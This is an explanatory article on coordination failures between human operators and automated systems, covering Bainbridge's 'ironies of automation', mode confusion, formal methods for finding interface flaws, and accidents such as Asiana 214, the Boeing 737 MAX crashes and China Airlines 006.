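# Coordination Failures Between People and Automated Systems in High-Stakes Work, and the Loss of Information for Human Decisions

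## What people and automated systems need from each other

Automated systems fly airliners for most of a journey, keep power plants within their limits, steer cars, score hospital patients for risk and pick out possible targets for armies. A person stays responsible for nearly all of this work. Pilots, control-room staff, drivers, clinicians and military analysts watch what the system does, and their employers (and often the law) expect them to step in when something goes wrong or to make the final decision. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such arrangements since the 1940s, starting with aircraft cockpits. In much of this research, they have found that the person who has to act often lacks the information or practice to act well.

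In this field, automation is any system that senses, analyses, recommends or acts in place of a person, whether it follows fixed rules or uses machine learning. The operator is the person who supervises the system, uses it or must take over from it. Human oversight, which the law often requires, means that a person can understand, monitor and overrule the system.

### From the world to the operator and back

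Suppose ice builds up on one wing of an airliner while the autopilot is flying. The iced wing produces less lift, so the aircraft tends to roll, and the autopilot keeps it level by holding the controls over to the other side. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA, use this kind of case to show how a crew can stay unaware of trouble until the autopilot nears the limit of the correction it can make. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may swing well off its path.

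Information about the ice could have been lost at several points between the wing and the pilots. The first is the sensor. A sensor measures only what someone installed it to measure, so a bank angle sensor does not detect ice. Sensors also break or freeze over. In hospitals and intelligence work, the equivalent of a sensor is often an entry in a record, which may be out of date. A reader can tell only if the entry includes its provenance, meaning where it came from and when someone last checked it.

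Information can also be lost in the automation itself, which filters, combines and compensates. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the icing pattern in general terms. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes the failure causes, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Machine learning systems can also discard information. In a 2024 commentary, the engineer Missy Cummings describes a case in which an AI vision system dropped sensed information that did not fit its predictions.

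The remaining information must then reach the operator through the display, but information can be displayed without helping anyone. Woods and Sarter found that pilots generally noticed a misunderstanding with the automation when the aircraft behaved unexpectedly, and seldom from the panel that showed the automation's status. The last step in taking in information is the operator's own situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

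Information can also be lost on its way from the operator to the automation. The automation interprets each command according to its current mode, an operating state with its own goals and rules, so the same command can have different effects in different modes. An operator who is mistaken about the current mode (mode confusion) can therefore give a command that has an unintended effect.

### Supervision, and the four stages a machine can take over

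Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A discussion published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's job into six tasks: planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience.

How hard the job is depends on which part of the task the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor that records a patient's pulse automates the first stage, and software that turns the pulse and other readings into a risk score automates the second. Software that recommends starting a drug automates the third, and a pump that adjusts the dose by itself automates the fourth. A decision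 support system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Some systems also have a deferral rule, under which they pass certain cases to a person instead of deciding them.

Sheridan and Verplank's older scheme had a single scale of ten levels. Ben Shneiderman, in a 2020 text hosted by STS Roundtable, objects that such a scale can represent only situations where more automation means less human control. He adds that Sheridan himself noted with concern in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The four stages are an improvement, since a designer can automate the first completely without automating the third. But they can also mislead, because a clinician may formally keep the decision yet depend on the machine for the facts if it provides only a score.

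### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's five-page paper deals mainly with process plants. It makes an argument in which the order of the steps matters, drawing partly on other people's studies, and reports no experiment of her own.

She starts with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. But designers also make errors, which cause operating problems. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them. Two tasks typically remain: checking that the automation works, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it does not.

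Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a novice. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary manual control, because something is probably wrong with the process at that point.

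Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that they would retain much from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

To take over from an automated system, an operator also needs to understand the current state of the process. Someone who controls a process by hand keeps predictions and half-made decisions about it in mind, and these take time to form. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm does not have that time. Later researchers used the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the reduced ability to notice a failure and take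 over after a period of only monitoring.

Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance, published by Mackworth in 1950, for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring a written log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more fundamental difficulty arises when a plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

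On this account, automation takes away the easy parts of a job and makes the hard parts harder. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the largest investment in training their operators.

Bainbridge accepts that automation is sometimes the better choice. She would have a plant shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, and she holds that a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response. She also cites simulator research by Ephrath and Young, which found that performance was better under manual control for a single loop but better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit. Her argument applies most strongly to a process that cannot simply stop and whose faults are rare but leave a person some time to act. She gives an aircraft in the air as an example of a process that must be stabilised instead of shut down.

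*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply, applies part of the criticism to the field of human factors itself. It argues that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of their usual remedies would work unless people adapted.

### From "human error" to coordination breakdown

Woods and Sarter found plenty of such adaptation among airline pilots, who worked around clumsy automation with their own tricks, cautionary notes and policies on which features to avoid. When the adaptation fails, the official explanation tends to be human error. Woods and Sarter report that breakdowns in human performance contribute to about 70–75% of aviation mishaps. In response to that figure, some people want to remove the human or prescribe every action, while others blame over-automation. Woods and Sarter, drawing heavily on Charles Billings's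 work on human-centred aviation automation, proposed a third explanation, a coordination breakdown in which the operator's understanding of the situation, or of what the automation will do, is incompatible with what the automation is set up to do.

Mode errors are the clearest example of a failure that depends on both the person and the machine. They occur when a user loses track of the configuration of a device that treats the same input differently in different configurations. Neither condition produces the error without the other, so it makes little sense to blame the pilot or the machine alone. Woods and Sarter reject "designer error" as firmly as "pilot error", since in their view accidents have several contributors, each necessary but none sufficient.

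The accidents that most worry some researchers begin with a minor problem, and a crew and its automation then turn a recoverable situation into a dangerous one through a series of small misjudgements. These researchers call the pattern "going sour". One reason it happens is that coordination takes more work just when people have the least time for it. As trouble mounts, they have more to monitor and communicate, and they must do any extra work needed to use the interface in the same few minutes. Afterwards, reviewers who know the outcome remark that all the necessary data was available.

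Woods and Sarter draw on conversations, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, and these sources agree. The researchers saw coordination breakdowns directly in full simulations. The same breakdowns occurred occasionally in airline service, where most did no harm but a few contributed to a near miss or an accident. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but much weaker evidence of how much of aviation's remaining risk it explains. Woods and Sarter say that only future data will show whether that share is growing.

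### What joint work requires

If the failure lies in coordination, it helps to know what coordination takes. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from human teams and listed four requirements:

- a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work together, which includes warning the others before dropping out;
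- mutual predictability;
- directability, the ability to change what the others are doing as conditions and priorities change;
- common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and keep in repair.

They illustrate the last with an Army exercise. A critical event appeared on the large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called the man to make sure. Everyone had access to the same display, but that did not give them common ground.

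Observability is how well the operator can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. It corresponds to the fifth of the ten challenges that Klein and colleagues derive for machines, which is to make their status and intentions obvious to teammates. Woods and Sarter distinguish it from data availability, which means only that the data exist somewhere. Their demanding test of a good display is whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. They also insist that observability is of limited use without directability. An operator who spots a flaw in the machine's plan but can correct it only by switching the machine off must take on the whole problem without tools while the situation worsens.

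These requirements can conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict. Every signal takes up attention, and an alarm with a fixed threshold will typically go off too early or too late. Klein and colleagues offered their list as a guide for research and judged in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter into the Compact as people do. The comparison with a human team helps generate requirements, but it does not show that a machine that meets them will make the work safer.

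### What accident collections can show

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a technical report from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, documents 26 automation-related accidents and incidents. The percentages usually quoted from it come from a later review of Gawron's list by Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness. Endsley found that 27% of the cases involved confusion about what the automation was doing, 58% involved lost situation awareness or being out of the loop, and 36% involved difficulty interacting with the automation. These add up to more than 100% because some cases had more than one problem. No whole number of cases out of 26 gives 36%, so that figure is best read as about nine cases. In a second breakdown, 61% of cases involved highly complex automation logic that did not perform as expected or as the situation required, 38% involved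 mode errors, and 8% involved erroneous inputs.

These needs overlap in practice. A pilot who does not understand the current mode has probably also lost track of where the aircraft is heading, and will struggle to direct it, so two careful analysts could classify the same accident differently.

These shares also do not measure risk. The collection shows that these failures happen to professional crews, but not how often, because it includes only cases in which automation was involved and something went wrong. Calculating a rate would require the number of flights on which crews used the same automation, including those on which they were just as confused but landed safely. A fair comparison would also have to count the accidents that automation prevented. Bainbridge noted a related problem in 1983, which is that some types of error may be reported more readily than others, and people may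 disagree about their origin.

### The 2024 dispute over "automation failure"

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who study nuclear control rooms, were concerned that experiments would not cover the right failures if analysts could not agree on categories. They proposed a taxonomy in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, and later replied to fifteen commentaries on it. The examples below come from accidents that one commentator, Randall Mumaw, compiled and that Skraaning and Jamieson matched to their categories in the reply.

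| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | Control logic, programming or hardware fails, or power is lost | Midwest Express 490: ice on the instruments removed reliable airspeed readings |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation runs outside the conditions of its design, or masks a failed component | Air Transat 236: an active automatic system camouflaged a component failure |
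| Human-automation interaction breakdown | Modes are hidden or unexpected, or the operator has no access to the automation's goals and capabilities | Asiana 214 and Turkish Airlines 1951 |
| Human and organisational slips or misconceptions | Someone switches a system on or off by accident, or lacks training in it | Eastern Air Lines 401: inadvertent deactivation |

The scheme usefully counts accidents as failures even when manufacturers say the system performed as designed.

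Endsley objected that the classification mixes causes with effects. An accidental deactivation, for instance, is classed as a human slip even though a poor interface may have caused it. She also thought the fourth category blamed operators, and pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Her alternative is a model of the barriers, such as design, training and company policy, that can stop a failure from becoming an accident.

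Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a taxonomy need not explain causes, and that most entries in the fourth category already refer to poor usability, inadequate training, workload or company policy. That answer is fair, but it leaves the boundary between the third and fourth categories unclear. They also resisted calls to count every unexpected behaviour as a failure, because a term that covers all bad outcomes gives an experimenter nothing to test. They had a similar complaint about the tradition of Woods and his colleagues, whose storytelling they enjoyed but whose concepts they found hard to test experimentally.

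Kanaan and Donmez provided the most useful evidence in the exchange. They reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and placed 93 failure events in the taxonomy. Of these, 82 were interaction breakdowns, and many of the studies used much the same takeover scenario. Only two studies included a systemic failure. No one defended the usual experimental practice of staging a few stereotyped failures in the fifteen commentaries. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded Endsley's last point, acknowledging that they had no evidence that the categories affect people differently. They were running simulator studies of systemic failures in nuclear process control to look for such evidence.

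## Hidden modes and unexpected automatic actions

Interaction breakdowns often begin with mode confusion, in which the operator is mistaken about the automation's current mode. Automation surprise is a wider category, in which the automation does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. Mode confusion often causes these surprises, but a failed sensor can also surprise a crew that knows which mode it selected.

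### How people lose track of a mode

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a hidden-mode incident that happened to Asaf Degani in his car. He was driving at about 40 mph in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control to that speed. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten the cruise control, and the car had no indicator to remind him. At his exit he lifted his foot, planning to coast down the ramp and take the curve at the end slowly. The cruise control took over again when his speed fell just below 40 mph, and the car sped out of his control into an intersection with no other cars in it.

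Pressing the accelerator had overridden the cruise control without switching it off. The return to automatic control was the only transition that happened without a direct action by the driver. The switches also looked the same whether the cruise control was merely on or was engaged at 40 mph and temporarily overridden. So even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell what would happen when he lifted his foot unless he remembered what he had done ten miles earlier. Andre and Degani hold that a display should make such memory unnecessary, which is a strict but reasonable requirement for a setting that can stay dormant for ten miles.

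A universal remote control shows how a single button can have several effects. A viewer presses VCR, starts a film, gets a phone call and presses MUTE. Nothing happens, because MUTE works only after the viewer presses TV, and the remote does not show which device it is set to operate. Designers of such products add functions faster than they add buttons, so what a button does comes to depend on a mode.

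Airliners have many more modes and many more ways to change them. Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, use a classification of mode changes by Vakil and colleagues. In a commanded transition, the pilot presses a button and the mode changes at once. In an automatic conditional transition, the pilot arms a mode that engages later, for example when the aircraft crosses the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. In an uncommanded transition, the mode changes without any action by the pilot, as when overspeed protection changes it to keep the aircraft within its limits.

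Vertical navigation (VNAV) flies the climb and descent programmed into the flight management computer. It uses a wind forecast to calculate the descent path. If an unexpected tailwind carries the aircraft too high, VNAV first lets it speed up to a limit and drift as much as 150 feet above the path. If that is not enough, VNAV switches from a mode that follows the path (VNAV PTH) to one that controls speed (VNAV SPD), and the aircraft leaves the path. Albano and colleagues, drawing on work by Duan and Haag, explain that the crew must then recover the path late in the flight, when they are already busy. The computer's DRAG REQUIRED message appears only after the problem has developed.

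The official source of mode information is the flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the pilot's main display that shows the modes as codes of two to four letters. Albano and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mumaw and colleagues, which found that pilots usually spent less than 5% of their viewing time looking at it. Pilots can also miss the effects of a wrong mode during an approach they are monitoring. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked 12 airline pilots to fly simulated approaches by commanding a descent angle. On one approach, the experimenter instead triggered the mode that commands a rate of descent, and the aircraft sank too fast. Ten of the 12 did not notice the problem before the aircraft was significantly off its path. Because the sample is small and the error was staged, the study provides little evidence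 of how often this happens, but individual carelessness is unlikely to explain why ten experienced pilots missed it.

### The same action with two different results

Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* starts from a crew's report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary incident reports. The crew were climbing to 27,000 feet and had just left 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set 24,000 in the altitude window, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet.

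The autopilot was working as designed. In Degani and Heymann's example, an aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet. At 7,000 feet, the autopilot switches by itself to a mode called Capture and starts to flatten the climb so that the aircraft levels off smoothly. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control asks for a lower altitude. If the pilot sets 8,000, the aircraft descends and levels off there, but if the pilot sets 6,000, it keeps climbing indefinitely at its current vertical speed.

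The result depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which Capture began. Degani and Heymann report that neither the manual nor the training covered this rule. The altitude at which Capture begins varies with the aircraft's climb rate, altitude and acceleration. The display does not show it before or after the mode changes, so a pilot could learn it only by looking at the altitude scale at the moment of the change.

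### Running two models side by side

In 2002 Degani and Heymann published a method for finding such flaws before an aircraft flies. It requires four descriptions:

- the machine model, which lists the machine's states and the events that move it from one to another;
- the operator's model, which does the same for what the manual and training lead the operator to expect;
- the display, which determines what the operator can see of each state and event;
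- the task, which sorts the machine's states into groups that the operator must be able to tell apart.

This style of description suits autopilots because logical statements make up more than 80% of the code in modern flight control systems, according to Degani and Heymann. The task description keeps the analysis manageable because an operator does not need to know everything about the machine, so two internal states that make no difference to the task can be treated as one.

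The analyst starts both models in their initial states and applies the same event to each. This gives a pair (m, u), where m is the machine's actual state and u is the state the operator's model predicts. The analyst then tries every possible event from every new pair until no new pairs appear. With a finite number of states the search must end, and a computer can do it. Three kinds of flaw can turn up:

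- An **error state** is a pair in which m and u belong to different groups in the task. The operator believes the machine is doing one thing when it is doing another.
- A **restricting state** is one in which some event can change the machine's mode, but the operator's model leaves that change out. The operator can then trigger it without knowing.
- An **augmenting state** is one in which the operator's model includes a response that the machine will not make. The viewer who presses MUTE in VCR mode is in this position.

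A simplified autopilot based on the Capture example illustrates the method. It has three states. In Climb A it climbs to the selected altitude and levels off. In Climb B it keeps climbing. In Hold it stays level. The display shows CLIMB for both A and B. The operator's model has only two states, climb and hold, and every climb in it ends at the selected altitude.

| Event | Machine's state | Display | What the operator's model predicts |
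|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects 9,000 feet and starts the climb | Climb A | CLIMB | Aircraft will level off at 9,000 |
| Aircraft passes 7,000 feet and begins to level off | Climb A | CLIMB | Aircraft will level off at 9,000 |
| At 8,500 feet, pilot selects 6,000 | Climb B | CLIMB | Aircraft will level off at 6,000 |
| Aircraft passes 9,000 feet | Climb B | CLIMB | Aircraft should be on its way to 6,000 |

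Three machine states and two operator states allow six pairs, but only three can occur here: (Climb A, climb), (Hold, hold) and (Climb B, climb). The last pair is an error state because the task requires the pilot to know whether the aircraft will level off. The pilot reaches this state in the third row of the table by selecting 6,000. If the pilot had selected 8,000 instead, the machine would have stayed in Climb A and the two models would still match.

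Teaching pilots the rule would not be enough. The operator's model would then contain both climb states, but the pilot still could not tell which one applies, because that depends on a starting altitude the display does not show. The autopilot follows a fixed rule, but to the pilot it appears non-deterministic, meaning that the same action from the same apparent state can have different results. Degani and Heymann conclude that only a change to the display or to the autopilot itself would remove the flaw. A later section describes how to generate a display without it.

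The method assumes that the machine's behaviour and the task description are correct, so it will not find a function that works as specified but should not exist. It also takes the operator's model from manuals and training, whereas real pilots forget some of what they learned and invent their own rules. A design that passes can therefore still confuse a tired crew, and a flaw the method finds may almost never matter in service. Estimating how often such flaws cause problems requires evidence from actual flights.

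### How often automation surprises pilots

Early studies of mode awareness covered only the first generation of airliners with computer screens in the cockpit, which had similar design philosophies. Sarter and Woods wanted to know whether pilots had the same difficulties with the Airbus A320, which gave its automation more autonomy and authority. They collected examples of automation surprises from A320 pilots, and asked how these pilots monitored the automation and what they thought of the aircraft's unusual flight controls. In some cases the automation did something the pilots didn't expect, and in others it failed to do something they did expect. These examples can't be used to estimate how often surprises occur. Sarter and Woods interpreted both kinds as signs of a mismatch between people and machine, so they expected a change in design to change both the kinds of surprise and their number.

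Albano and colleagues tried to measure how often pilots experience mode confusion. In June 2021 they posted a 19-question survey online and recruited airline pilots through message groups and an association of aircrew at the Brazilian airline Gol. The 145 respondents reported an average of about two episodes in their last year of flying (2.01 ± 0.40), and a third reported none. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a trade article, attributes to Joris Field, a researcher at the National Aerospace Library, a survey with the same sample size and average.

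89% of the pilots said that the vertical flight path, with its associated speed control, had the most complex and confusing modes. They most often named the three VNAV modes as ones that had confused them, and they considered the approach, the go-around (an abandoned landing) and the descent the riskiest phases. The consequences were usually small. In 81 answers, pilots reported no effect on the flight. In 40, the crew had corrected the vertical path, and in 12 the approach had become unstable or ended in a go-around. One pilot ticked "accident" but gave no details.

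De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, found a similar result among 200 Dutch airline pilots, who each reported about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. The higher figure is consistent with the Brazilian survey because surprise is the wider category. But both surveys depend on memory, and pilots can report only the confusion they eventually noticed. In the Brazilian survey, 81% of respondents also flew the Boeing 737, so its comparison of manufacturers means little.

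Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched airline crews' ASRS incident reports from 2012 and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the pilots. Controllers spotted the problem before the pilots, or at the same moment, in 20% of these cases, and they were first in 63% of the deviations from course. In the Brazilian survey, however, no pilot said that air traffic control had pointed out the confusion. The difference probably arises because an episode that a controller noticed is more likely to be reported, while one that a pilot quietly corrected is more likely to appear only in a survey.

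In 64% of the 234 reports, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Trippe and Mauro coded only ten reports as unexpected mode changes, though a pilot who reports leaving the planned path may well have been in the wrong mode. They identified what triggered the surprise in 213 cases, and in 140 of these (66%) it was something the pilots had done. That figure alone does not show that pilots were to blame. In 52% of the 140 cases they were trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in another 20% they were dealing with an equipment problem. Pilot actions without either prompt account for only about 18% of the 213 cases.

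### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The crew were too high on a visual approach, and the pilot at the controls selected a mode that flies the aircraft to the altitude set in the autopilot's window. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

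Pulling the levers back in that mode also switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to HOLD. In HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The pilot expected it to keep the aircraft at its target of 137 knots, but the speed fell far below that, and the crew started a go-around too late.

In the formal method's terms, the pilot passed through a restricting state, because his action had an effect that was missing from his model of the aircraft. He then remained in an error state until the aircraft was nearly on the ground. But the autothrottle's mode and the falling airspeed were both on the display, unlike the altitude at which Capture begins.

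The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified the crew's errors as the probable cause in its 2014 report. The crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly and delayed the go-around. The board's list of contributing factors included fatigue, the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches, and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

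### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, crashed and killed a total of 346 people. In both accidents, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would feel and pitch like the previous 737. It relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The Lion Air crew's manuals did not explain MCAS.

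Barshi, Degani and colleagues applied formal modelling to part of the system in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. The horizontal stabiliser at the tail can pitch the nose up or down. Pilots move it with a thumb switch or a hand wheel. Three automatic systems can also move it: the autopilot, a speed trim system and MCAS. If one of these systems runs away, the pilot can normally stop the stabiliser motor by moving the control column in the opposite direction, which operates a switch under the cockpit floor. But MCAS was meant to act while the pilot was pulling back, so the designers disabled the floor switch whenever MCAS was active.

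A pilot who felt the nose going down therefore could not predict whether pulling back would stop the movement, because that would work if the autopilot was responsible but not if MCAS was. Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode error built into the design. It is also an augmenting state, since the pilot had reason to expect a response that the machine would not make.

The trouble on Lion Air 610 started before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating his control column to warn of an imminent stall, and it continued for the rest of the flight. Seconds after it began, alerts indicated that the left and right instruments showed different altitudes and airspeeds. The 737 has separate equipment on each side, and the crew must work out which side has failed. The captain called for the actions that pilots memorise for unreliable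 airspeed, but the first officer did not respond and later had trouble finding the checklist.

The crew then retracted the flaps, as on any normal flight, which armed MCAS without their knowledge. When the nose went down, the captain extended the flaps slightly and trimmed the nose back up. If the flaps had stayed extended, MCAS would not have activated again, and Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight could have landed safely. But the flaps went up again, and the cockpit transcript contains no discussion of it. The captain countered 21 MCAS activations with the thumb switch but did not mention that he was doing so. When he asked the first officer to take over, the first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

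Barshi and colleagues attribute some of the crew's behaviour to fear and the loss of working memory under stress. That is plausible, given the noise and the constant stall warning, but they inferred it from a transcript. The sequence of alerts and control inputs is much firmer evidence.

Boeing had intended every MAX to show a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had not bought. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the missing message also affected maintenance, because pilots could not record an alert that never appeared, and mechanics therefore did not have it to help them identify the miscalibrated sensor. In flight, the message would have alerted pilots to the bad reading, but not to MCAS moving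 the stabiliser.

Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it with the thumb switch and, if necessary, cut off the electric motor. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by producing the stabiliser movement alone, without the stick shaker and disagreement alerts that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions were wrong, though consistent with industry guidelines. Because of these assumptions, Boeing had considered it acceptable for MCAS to depend on one sensor. The later section on legal duties covers what regulators should require of such tests.

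### Was it the training?

Some people blame these accidents mainly on poor training or airmanship, and they have evidence. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They did not know about MCAS either, but they cut off the electric trim and landed safely. The Indonesian report lists problems with the accident crew's manual flying, checklist use and communication among nine contributing factors, and notes that similar weaknesses had appeared in their training. After the Ethiopian crash, the NTSB objected that Ethiopia's investigators, who blamed MCAS, had paid too little attention to how the crew handled trim and thrust. When Albano and colleagues asked pilots for the best protection against mode confusion, 86% chose closer monitoring or more training, and 14% chose better cockpit alerts.

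The comparison with the previous day's flight is less decisive than it looks, though, because that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. They also did not record the stick shaker's activation or the trim procedure in the aircraft's log, so the next crew and the mechanics did not have that information. Ethiopian 302 crashed even though, according to Barshi and colleagues, its crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had reviewed the procedure for disabling it.

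The investigations treat crew performance and bad design as compatible explanations. The Indonesian report lists both among its nine factors, and the NTSB also cited both in the Asiana crash.

Whether more training would help depends on what information the cockpit provides. An Asiana pilot who understood HOLD could have read it on the display and pushed the levers forward. A 737 pilot could learn to trim against any unwanted nose-down movement and then cut off the motor, without first identifying the cause. Doing this amid false stall warnings takes practice under realistic conditions. Training cannot help a pilot read a Capture altitude that the aircraft does not display.

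Ordinary training may also fail to teach pilots how automation works. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had behaved unexpectedly, and could use 178 of the questionnaires. The table gives the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

| Event | Pilots with only acceptable explanations |
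|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the radio beam leading to the runway | 83% |
| The pilot sets a lower altitude during Capture, and the aircraft keeps climbing | 49% |
| The aircraft does not turn when the pilot selects a new heading just after take-off | 48% |
| The aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| The aircraft misses an altitude restriction on a programmed descent | 21% |

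Pilots did best where they would face the same difficulty flying by hand, and worst where the answer depended on calculations inside the flight management computer. The Capture event resembles the one Degani and Heymann analysed. An answer could count as correct if it gave an accurate cause without explaining how that cause produced the behaviour, so the 49% is not evidence that half the pilots knew the hidden rule.

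Rank, years of flying, flight hours and the source of a pilot's automation training did not predict the quality of the explanations. Albano and colleagues had found that pilots with more hours reported less confusion. Both findings can be true if experience teaches pilots to avoid or quickly correct a surprise without teaching them why it happened. Such experience would be less useful when a surprise was unfamiliar.

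Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes two ways of explaining such events. Investigators can compare an individual's performance with a norm or, as he prefers, examine how people made sense of the situation with the culture, colleagues and older systems around them. He applies the second approach to an accident in which the pilots had no relevant training, written guidance or documentation, and were unlikely to have gained any relevant experience. In such a case, a finding of poor airmanship gives an airline little to correct.

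Mauro and colleagues still want better training, arguing that airlines often teach only the steps of approved procedures, which leaves pilots without an explanation when conditions do not match those procedures. They would teach what each mode controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what happens when it reaches or misses that target. Their study shows a gap that such training might fill, but they did not test whether trained pilots would be surprised less often.

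## Displays and alarms that conceal or bury faults

An operator can know which mode the automation is in and still miss a fault when the control system hides the evidence. The automation may compensate for the fault until it no longer can. An indicator may show what the control system commanded instead of what happened. Alarms may arrive faster than anyone can read them, or the alarm system may stop working without any sign that it has.

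### An autopilot that ran out of control

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine failed to speed up after a routine throttle change. About a minute and a half later, the engine lost power. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the airline's manual did not class this as an emergency. The same engine had lost thrust on two other flights in the previous four days, and both had reached their destinations.

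When an outer right engine fails, the remaining engines turn the aircraft to the right and the right wing tends to drop. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot couldn't control the rudder, so it held the wing up by turning the control wheel to the left, but only as far as 22.9 degrees. The flight recorder showed the autopilot needing more and more of that range as the aircraft slowed.

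| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left | about 250 knots |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left | 243 knots |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | about 3° left | falling |
| 10:13:58 | close to the limit | level | falling |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right | 225 knots |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right | 221 knots |

For the first half of this sequence, the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, gave the captain no reason to worry. The heading drifted only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. Apart from the airspeed, the only sign of trouble in the cockpit was the position of the control wheel. The captain's hands were not on it, and he did not normally look at it when scanning his instruments.

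The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed, and at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. In cloud, the pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon. The dive tore off large parts of the horizontal tail and seriously injured two of the 274 people on board.

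The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. It also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The recorder data supports both findings, but for different parts of the sequence. The attitude indicator did not show the problem until 10:13:58. It then showed a growing bank to the right for 52 seconds, and it was directly beside the airspeed indicator the captain was watching.

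A gauge showing how much of its range the autopilot had used would have given an earlier warning. Based on the recorder's data, it would have shown about 30% at 10:12:30 and 87% at 10:13:10, 100 seconds before the captain took over.

### Too much automation, or too little feedback?

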